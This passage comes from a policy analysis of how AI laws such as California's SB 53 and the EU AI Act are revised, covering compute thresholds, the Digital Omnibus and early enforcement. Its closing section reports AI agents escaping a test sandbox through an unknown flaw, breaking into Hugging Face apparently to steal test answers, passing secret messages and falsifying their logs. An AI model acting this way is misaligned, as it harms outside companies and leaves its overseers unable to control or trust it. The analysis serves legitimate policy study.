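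Yearly updates could not have answered this objection, because the agency could have changed the computation threshold but not replaced it with another criterion. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same weakness. It still selects models by the 10^26 threshold and gives officials less power to change it. But it imposes lighter duties than the earlier bill, so mistakes about which models it covers matter less.

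SB 53 nearly kept a power to update its definition of a "large developer". In July 2025 the bill still allowed the state's Attorney General to change the definition by regulation (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). By September the legislature had removed this power, along with compulsory audits and several other provisions, to satisfy opponents (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Organised opposition came largely from business and technology groups, such as the Chamber of Progress. The legislature replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology.

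### What the yearly review can and cannot do

The resulting review clause is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must report to the legislature on whether the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer need changing, and if so how. *From Veto to Victory*, a commentary by the law firm BCLP, concludes that the review "ensures the regulation stays current", but the review cannot ensure this because the legislature has no duty to vote on the recommendations or respond to them.

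Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives a more modest account of the review. As computing becomes cheaper, more developers will cross the fixed threshold, and the review gives legislators a regular chance to keep the law from covering companies they never meant to include.

The California Department of Technology has begun its first round. It says it invited comments through an online form until the end of May 2026 and plans to publish them with the commenters' names. As of August, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, listed no completed report. The register lists a deadline every January up to 2039 and gives no end date for the duty.

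Bills that pass in the summer normally take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of each house votes to make them effective at once. If the legislature accepts the first recommendations, a new threshold would therefore normally apply from January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they would be nearly 13 times larger by then. The department should therefore recommend a threshold suited to 2028 or later, rather than to the models people described to it in 2026.

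The statute also steers the department towards keeping a compute threshold. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three, while capability tests do badly. Arnold and Bernardo had asked the governor's expert group to add other considerations, including how closely a measure tracks risk and how hard it is to evade. The statute lists neither of these, although the department may still consider the scientific literature.

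Other definitions fall outside the review, including one of the first that officials wanted to change. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although certain kinds of deception by a model also count. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers might therefore go unreported. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September after incidents of roughly this kind, the Governor of California asked a different agency to recommend a broader definition within two months. The governor's November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), included a proposal for wider incident reporting.

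The gap also weakens SB 53 as a source of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to reduce the dilemma, because the law produces evidence for later laws. From January 2027, the legislature will receive yearly summaries of reported incidents and employee warnings, at about the same time as the department's advice. Legislators will learn less from the incident summaries if companies don't have to report near misses.

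### Letting companies do the updating

Companies write the part of SB 53 that is easiest to change. Each large developer publishes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk and must review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Because developers choose their own safety techniques, legislators do not have to amend the statute when a better technique appears.

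AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, supports this approach. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. However, a company can also weaken its framework when it revises it. The duty to publish a justification exposes the change to criticism but doesn't prevent it. Revisions also can't make up for an outdated threshold, because they only affect companies that the law already covers.

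New York and Illinois also wrote the 10^26 figure into their statutes, so their officials face the same difficulty as California's. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, instead lets a presidential decree set the amount of training compute above which safety duties apply. The government can change that amount by issuing a new decree, while the legislature keeps control over the duties and over whether to use training compute at all.

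### A comparison of eight European laws

Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, asked how well EU digital laws can adapt. He assessed eight laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria. Besides the AI Act, they included the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. His main findings were:

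- about three-quarters of the laws require someone to collect data on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms;
- reviews typically come every three to five years;
- six of the laws contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that turn a compulsory review into an optional one;
- only the Commission can start a revision under any of the eight.

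Schrepel concludes that the EU has built "sensors without reflexes", meaning that officials gather information but little obliges them to act on it. The compute threshold fits this description because the Commission must update it but is entirely free to decide when that duty applies.

Two of Schrepel's statements about the AI Act are wrong, though, and both make the Act look more rigid than it is. He writes that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them, when Article 7(3) allows it to remove them. A list that could only grow would be good evidence for Dickinson's fear that regulation accumulates. Schrepel also writes that the Commission "may" propose revisions under Article 112(10), but the wording is "shall, if necessary". This error makes less practical difference because the Commission still decides whether a revision is necessary.

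His finding about the Commission's monopoly is correct, but it is weak evidence of how well these laws were drafted. Under the EU's treaties, the Commission proposes nearly all legislation and also receives delegated powers. The eight laws could have given other bodies a right to demand a review, but could not have let a national regulator rewrite an EU law.

A study of legal texts also measures what powers officials have to revise a law, not whether they use them. The US Clean Air Act would score well for its five-year reviews, yet the limit on lead stayed the same for three decades. The AI Act scores badly on how quickly full legislation can change it, yet EU legislators amended it through full legislation in 2026, three years before its first general review. To find out whether a revision clause works, researchers would have to track what officials did after the technology changed, as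 Wagner and colleagues did for American agency rules.

Schrepel wants continuous, machine-readable reports from AI companies, and he considers even a yearly review far too slow for a technology that can change in weeks. Regulators would benefit from learning about problems sooner, but they wouldn't need to change the rules as quickly, and companies could hardly comply with duties that changed every few weeks. His proposal to keep basic principles in the statute and move technical details into measures that officials can amend is more practical, and the AI Act already does this in part.

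### Telling officials what an update is for

A power to update a law is safer if the law states its purpose. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a purpose clause, which sets out what a definition should achieve so that whoever revises it has a guide. Such a clause might require revised definitions to cover only the most advanced models in some field, or only models that substantially increase a named risk. This keeps an agency from turning a law about catastrophes into one about ordinary chatbots, and it gives critics a standard for judging a new threshold.

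The purpose of an updating clause can matter more than its procedure. SB 53 calls for a definition that covers models "at the frontier", so the department should recommend a higher threshold as the largest models grow. SB 1047 was aimed at models that pose a "significant risk" of critical harm, so an agency might have wanted to lower the threshold as efficiency gains made smaller models more dangerous, although the cost condition would have thwarted the attempt. Legislators who copy an updating clause without considering its purpose may get a threshold that moves in the wrong direction.

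A purpose clause also needs someone to enforce it. Congress required presidents to explain how each new limit on computer exports would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found the explanations inadequate, but presidents raised the limits anyway. California's legislature can reject poor advice from the Department of Technology. In the EU, either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act it considers mistaken, but neither can use that veto to make the Commission adopt one.

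### Triggers and end dates

To prevent inaction, Schrepel proposes defining measurable events that oblige officials to start a review. One such event might be a leading model falling below the threshold, as OpenAI's GPT-5 probably did in the American case. He would also let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review. Starting a review automatically is safer than changing a threshold automatically. If a threshold is tied to the largest training run, one company can move it, whereas a company that triggers a review only makes officials look at the evidence.

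But the more people who can trigger a review, the more time a small regulator will spend on reviews. Companies might demand one whenever a rule became inconvenient. A law could reduce this problem by requiring a short public answer to each request and a full review only when the evidence is strong. That would still improve on Article 51(3), under which the Commission doesn't have to explain why it hasn't changed the threshold.

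Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 expires on a set date, but the AI Act limits how long the Commission has the power to change it. The power over the compute threshold lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If either objected, the threshold would remain in force but the Commission could no longer update it, and the yearly review of high-risk uses and banned practices would also stop. The time limit protects the legislators' control but makes an outdated rule more likely to survive.

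A time limit is more useful on a provision that prevents other lawmakers from acting. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A weak federal standard could then block better state laws only for that period, unless Congress extended it, though three years is a long time in AI.

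### Legal certainty and democratic control

Companies have good reasons to dislike a law that officials can easily change. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the AI Act makes uncertainty permanent by turning systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain" legal category. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its developer stayed below 10^25 operations. The threshold could also change during a training run. Training requires developers to commit computing resources well in advance, as the Act's preamble acknowledges in a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons.

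Arnold and Bernardo accept that unpredictable changes would make it harder for companies to plan. They propose regular review dates, a fixed procedure, advance notice and limits on how much an update can change. Legislators could also apply a new threshold only to training runs that begin after it takes effect. With these protections, developers would know when the rules might change and the limits of any change.

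A number that only the legislature can change may offer less certainty than it appears to. Legislators may leave it alone for years, then change it suddenly after an accident, along with much else. Companies covered by California's SB 53 had a year of stable definitions before the governor asked for proposals, due within two months, on compulsory audits, a "kill switch" and new reporting duties. Regular, limited updates might not have prevented that, but they could have removed one reason for a larger revision.

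The democratic objection is that elected legislators, not officials, should decide whom a law burdens. An agency that can redefine "frontier model" can extend a law to companies whose representatives never had a chance to oppose it. Arnold and Bernardo list this fear of overreach among the main barriers to updating. The fear is a fair reason to leave decisions about basic categories to the legislature.

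The objection is weaker for numerical thresholds, because leaving a threshold unchanged also alters who has to comply. Each new developer that crosses the threshold and earns enough revenue takes on the full duties of SB 53 without any legislator voting to include it. To control the law's coverage, the legislature has to revisit the number or authorise someone else to do so.

Legislators can keep the final say without passing a bill for each revision. In the EU, a delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. SB 1047 would have required approval from a board appointed by the governor and legislative leaders. If a state's constitution allowed it, a legislature could let an agency move a threshold within a fixed range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 operations, and require a new law for anything beyond that. Legislators would then decide how much discretion to give the agency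 before they knew which companies would gain from it.

The agency would also need the expertise to use its discretion well. Arnold and Bernardo warn that state agencies may lack the staff and knowledge to update technical definitions, and they recommend assigning the updates to a body with access to data and outside experts. California gave the job to a department that mainly approves and oversees the state's own information technology projects. Without its own expertise, the department will have to rely heavily on the comments it receives, and the companies that train frontier models know the most about those models.

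## How AI rules were actually revised, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission has been able to change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act since August 2024, but has not done so. The EU's legislators amended the Act through the full legislative procedure, which is supposed to be slower, in less than eight months between November 2025 and July 2026. The record since 2021 in Europe and the United States suggests that deadlines, elections and scandals affected how quickly rules were revised more than officials' legal powers did.

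### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by intended use. General-purpose systems did not fit this scheme, and legislators noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT made it obvious. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing the member states' negotiations in the Council, circulated a text with an article that mostly exempted "general purpose AI systems". A company would have had no duties merely for selling such a system. A customer who put it to a high-risk use would have taken on the duties instead.

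The member states then changed their minds. Their common position of December 2022, adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. The requirements would apply once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. The high-risk category did not suit these systems. A developer can test a CV-sorting program for bias against women, but it can't run an equivalent test for every use that customers might find for a language model.

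In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for AI models. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead and resisted until late in the negotiations, but in December the negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. All providers must document their models and respect copyright, and providers of the most capable models must also manage systemic risk. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) lists the chapter among the changes that the Council and the Parliament made to the Commission's proposal.

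The revision took two years from the Slovenian text to the agreement, and the Commission could not fine anyone under the new chapter until August 2026. It was easier than most revisions because the Act was still a bill and no company had yet spent money on complying with it. This supports part of the case for waiting, since the EU would have had to reopen a finished law if it had passed the 2021 draft quickly. But legislators could add the chapter only because they already had a bill to add it to. The American states had no such bill when ChatGPT appeared, and their first law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, five months after the EU's chapter began to apply.

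### Whether agents strain the same categories

AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a web browser. They became common after legislators had finished the Act, which doesn't mention them. In questions and answers current in April 2026, the European Commission said the existing definitions are sufficient, though it called its thinking on agents "only preliminary". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The ban on harmful manipulation covers agents, and an agent with a high-risk use must meet the high-risk requirements. Officials can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as a systemic risk.

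The Commission is right that the Act covers agents, but the Act's duties may still fit them badly. Suppose a company sells an office agent that reads email, books travel and will rank job applicants if asked. The Act treats ranking applicants as a high-risk use, but whether the agent is a high-risk system depends largely on what its provider intended it for, which may have been nothing more specific than office work. The same problem arose with language models under the 2021 draft.

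The Commission's guidelines on modified models fit agents poorly too. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. A company that turns a model into an agent by adding tools and instructions may use none, so it would have no duty to assess systemic risk, even if its additions made the model far more dangerous. The original developer is supposed to take account of the software that others may foreseeably build around its model, but can't foresee all of it.

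A company could also train an old model to act as a much more capable agent and still have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That deadline applies to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, and the Commission accepts that it may apply to versions of them released now. The Commission treats every version that a company develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, because nobody has found a good way to decide which changes make a model new.

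Two agents built on the same model may have different supervisors. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office normally supervises an agent if the same corporate group developed both the agent and its model, while national authorities supervise most others. Agents that companies use only internally raise the question of whether the Act applies, because it defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is outside the Act.

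The Act's categories cover agents better than the 2021 draft's categories covered general-purpose models, because someone has duties for the model inside almost any agent. But the Act assigns its duties concerning large-scale risk to the company that trained the model, and those duties will fit less well as more of the danger comes from what other companies build around that model.

### The dispute over 10^25

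Some of the sharpest criticism of the compute threshold came from experts the Commission had appointed. They chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the chairs issued a statement the same day, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They wrote that the threshold may have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models, but that by some estimates it would cover hundreds within a few years.

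The chairs were counting companies, whereas most forecasts count models, and one company may train several. A list of more than 30 models therefore does not by itself show that their assumption had failed. Still, they had designed the chapter for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Providers following it have to assess risk throughout a model's life and keep their methods at least as good as the state of the art, which is demanding for a small company with one ageing model just above the threshold. The Code does allow smaller firms to comply in simpler ways.

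The chairs suggested several remedies:

- raising the threshold, or otherwise updating it;
- giving providers a fast and reliable way to show that a model above it does not belong in the class;
- exploring thresholds based on something other than compute, such as capabilities;
- announcing that the AI Office would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

The last of these would not have required changing the law. The chairs also described a problem that may explain much of the later delay. The AI Office's staff were excellent but too few, and urgent deadlines took up all their time, so it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. The Commission can hardly update the threshold "when necessary" if no one has time to check whether an update is needed. The chairs asked for a foresight unit and 100 people in the office's safety unit.

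Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were also pressing for a higher threshold, but for a different reason, which was to ease the burden on local firms. France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, was among the experts who also supported a revision.

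An expert who wants officials to focus on the most dangerous models and a government that wants to spare a national company can both ask for a threshold of 10^26, but they are less likely to agree on what should accompany it. The Joint Research Centre's study proposed that figure with the expectation that the Commission would also designate dangerous smaller models. A government mainly protecting its own industry has little reason to want that.

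The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. If officials postpone both, they will lack an up-to-date threshold and a better way to identify the models it misses.

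Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The threshold was still 10^25 when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and it has not changed since. In the 17 months between the chairs' statement and December 2026, the largest training runs would have grown about tenfold at the usual rate of fivefold a year.

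The European Commission does not appear to have used its power to designate models below the threshold either. Article 52 of the Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting confidential business information. Its April questions and answers explain how designation works but name no designated model, and its July announcement on enforcement mentions no designation. According to that announcement, the panel of 60 independent scientists that can alert officials to dangerous models had only recently held its first meeting.

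This weakens a common defence of the threshold, which is that officials can make up for its errors case by case. They have the power to do this, but they have only just acquired some of the expert help they need.

The Commission did adapt the rules in smaller ways, through guidance. Under its guidelines, developers must count the computation they use to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible, but not the computation used to train the model that generated it. The Commission also said it would consider updating the Code at least every two years, and faster in an emergency, which is close to what the chairs had requested. Guidance is quick to issue and settles questions that would otherwise go to lawyers, but it can't change the Act's computation threshold, and a court may interpret the Act differently.

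### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Legislators kept the threshold but changed much of the rest of the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The main effect was to delay the Act's duties. Those for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

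The immediate reason was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows the official European standards can presume that its high-risk system complies with the Act. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Several member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

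So the part of the Act with the more durable wording could not start on time, while the chapter with the ageing number did. General wording helps a law last, but someone has to turn it into requirements engineers can follow, and the standards bodies had not finished doing this after more than three years. The appointed experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in nine months. Their task was narrower, since the safety chapter concerned only a few companies, and following the Code does not give a company the same presumption of compliance as following the standards would.

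Under the Commission's original proposal, published on 19 November 2025, high-risk duties would have applied six or twelve months after officials confirmed that standards or other aids were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. This conditional start resembled the sunrise clauses that Dickinson and Frazier recommend. The Council and the Parliament both preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around. But if the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, legislators will have to choose between enforcing duties that companies find hard to interpret and postponing them again.

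### How much of it was adaptation

The Omnibus grew out of both the problem with standards and a political campaign to cut regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, traces it to the Commission's promise to reduce burdens on business and to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would have come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. Postponing the high-risk rules accounted for €68 million to €204 million.

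The duty to train staff in AI had applied since February 2025. The case for weakening it was that it cost too much, particularly for small firms, rather than that standards were late or the technology had changed. Legislators accepted only part of the proposal. Under the final law, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, but they must still take measures to support that understanding, so the saving will probably be smaller than the Commission estimated.

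The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. That was a poor reason to skip one, since the amendments postponed the Act's largest set of duties by more than a year. Without an assessment, legislators had estimates of what companies would save but no comparable estimate of what the people affected by high-risk AI would lose.

Some support for the delay came from outside big business, which suggests the problem with standards was real. SMEunited, which represents small firms, argued that its members needed finished standards before the rules applied. The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of fixing the Act's practical problems but opposed weakening the duty on staff training. Consumer and civil society groups objected to the delay itself. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*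 (Köver, 2026), published on a German digital-rights site, described the political deal in May as a softening of companies' duties. By July, industry was calling the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups were saying it went too far, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026).

Some of the loosening did correct over-inclusive rules. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. Legislators concluded that the original definition of "safety component" was unclear and could cover too much, so they narrowed it to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A feature that only makes a machine more convenient no longer counts. Legislators also moved AI in machinery to the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must amend by August 2028 to include equivalent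 requirements.

Postponing the high-risk rules could also leave some sensitive systems permanently outside them, as Soares (2026) pointed out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. The rules generally do not apply to systems that were on the market before the start date unless their design changes significantly. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, if one unit of a given type and model was on the market in time, the company can keep selling identical units. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless, but sixteen extra months allow many more hiring software products for private employers to qualify for the exemption.

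### A ban written in less than a year

The Omnibus also made the Act stricter by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, often known as "nudification" apps, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban. Around the New Year, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people and posted them on the social network X. By 18 March the Council and two parliamentary committees had both adopted positions that included a ban. Legislators wrote in the preamble that technological and social developments since the Act's adoption had made the ban necessary. It is the clearest case in the Omnibus of legislators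 updating the law in response to changes in technology, and it began to apply less than a year after the scandal.

The ban contains no compute threshold and names no technique. It covers systems intended to produce such material, and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it because their provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the standard will rise as safeguards improve. The ban is also narrow, since it applies only to realistic depictions and still lets providers develop general image-making abilities. Its wording should age well because it describes a harm that people will recognise whatever software produces it, which is harder to do for a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

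Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), an essay by the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, praises the ban as a specific solution to a demonstrable problem. She thinks the rest of the Omnibus mostly bought time, and writes that postponing the deadlines "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". The standards still have to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, and too few testing bodies are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. In her view, only a limited number of frontier developers can say with confidence whether a model exceeds 10^25 operations.

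Her argument about standards is persuasive, because a standard that is too general to use will be no more useful in 2027. Her objection to the threshold is weaker. Most companies never come near 10^25 operations in training and can be sure of that without a precise calculation. The few that come close have to estimate their compute before a large training run, and the Commission's guidelines give them two methods. She also understates how much else changed. The new definition of a safety component and the transfer of machinery changed what some companies must do as well as when.

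Going by the reasons legislators gave, the ban was the only main change made in response to new technology. They attributed the postponement to the EU's own failure to prepare, and the weaker duty on staff training to cost. Political pressure affected all three changes, since a government can deal with a missing standard by issuing temporary guidance or hiring more staff, but the EU mostly chose to delay.

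### The American record

In the United States, governments abandoned or postponed several major AI rules without first finding that their categories had become obsolete.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. A lower threshold, of 10^23, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly. The department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never completed them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

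The 10^26 figure remained in use after the order ended, less than 15 months after it was issued. Federal officials had adopted the figure as a stopgap, but it became harder to revise once the three states had put it into their statutes.

The AI Diffusion Framework was even shorter-lived. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to control exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three groups, with few restrictions on close allies and caps on what most others could buy. It also required a licence to export the weights, or learned numerical values, of the most powerful closed models. A closed model no more powerful than the best openly available one was exempt, so the control would have loosened automatically as open models improved.

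Nobody found out whether this self-adjusting control worked, because the department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials said that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with the countries it placed in the second group. Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule from the start. The new administration objected to the policy as a whole, so it would have rescinded the rule even with a better threshold.

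Colorado's AI Act came closest to the EU's high-risk rules. It required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024 and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators could not agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, so in a special session that August they postponed the Act to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to apply from January 2027.

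The Colorado Act had no numerical threshold that could go out of date, and its wording was fairly technology-neutral. Its opponents objected to the cost and breadth of its duties. As in the EU, postponing the law did not settle the disagreement about its content, although the delay gave legislators time to write a replacement.

### What set the pace

Most of these revisions had little to do with how fast AI was improving.

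| Revision | What mainly prompted it | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU chapter on general-purpose models, 2023 | A new kind of model | Stricter |
| Executive Order 14110 revoked, January 2025 | A change of president | Looser |
| Diffusion Framework withdrawn, May 2025 | A change of president and objections from industry | Looser |
| Colorado's Act postponed in 2025 and replaced in 2026 | Cost and breadth of the duties | Looser |
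| EU high-risk duties postponed, 2026 | Missing standards and authorities | Looser |
| EU duty on staff training weakened, 2026 | Cost | Looser |
| EU ban on nudification apps, 2026 | A new use of AI and a public scandal | Stricter |
| EU threshold left at 10^25 | No decision | Covers more of them each year |

Revisions to existing rules therefore mostly loosened them. The table leaves out new laws, which tightened regulation. California, New York and Illinois added duties for frontier developers in 2025 and 2026, and California's governor proposed stronger ones within a year of the first taking effect. Governments mostly relaxed broad duties that affected many businesses and added narrow ones that addressed a visible harm or applied to a few very large companies.

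Governments withdrew or postponed three of the loosened rules before they took effect. Laws that stay in force for a long time may still harden, as Dickinson and Frazier predict, but a rule seems easiest to loosen just before it takes effect. Companies can already see what it will cost them, while the people it would protect don't yet have any benefits to lose.

The threshold in the EU Act is the main exception to the loosening, because it covers more companies as training runs grow, although nobody voted to make it stricter. Legislators passed the Omnibus in less than eight months because the high-risk duties would otherwise have applied on 2 August 2026 without standards. The Commission faces no comparable deadline for revising the threshold. An expiry date for the threshold would give officials a similar reason to act, provided the law also specified what would apply if they missed it.

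## What imperfect AI rules achieved while in force

An imperfect rule can only help until it goes out of date, so the case for such rules depends heavily on their first few years. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Both have changed what companies write down and what officials can ask them, but there is much less evidence that either has made a model safer.

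### What SB 53 added to voluntary practice

AI companies were publishing safety policies before any law required it. The first did so in September 2023, and twenty companies eventually promised to under commitments launched at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025. At least eight of the twenty had therefore not kept their promise when SB 53 was about to take effect.

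The legal deadlines probably improved these documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

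SB 53 made the frameworks enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own published framework, or misleads the public about following it, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires a public report with each new frontier model and an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Policymakers previously had little regular information about internal use, which matters because companies usually run their strongest models themselves before anyone else can.

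Companies have some control over how much of their policy the state can enforce. Anthropic published a separate document for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, according to TensorFeed. A company can put cautious, easily met promises in the legal document and more ambitious ones in the voluntary document, which it can change whenever it likes. Some companies were also promising less even as they wrote fuller frameworks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

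The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk "high", and the watchdog argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model couldn't, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this and that its framework's wording was ambiguous.

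The state's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Still, without SB 53, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, but not of breaking a California law about that promise. The dispute also shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules, since a company that writes vague rules is harder to catch breaking them.

Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported. CalMatters (2025) noted that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and that even legislators may receive redacted copies. The state's first anonymised summary is due by January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Mission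 Local reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The published frameworks show that companies are doing part of what the law requires, so her remark applies better to the reports that only the state receives.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the agents in a test environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service. About 700 agents took part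 in the attack, according to Mission Local.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers this kind of event only under narrow conditions. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, policy researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

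Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the agents had used deception. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. The exception for tests probably doesn't settle the matter either, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability inside a sandbox and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company.

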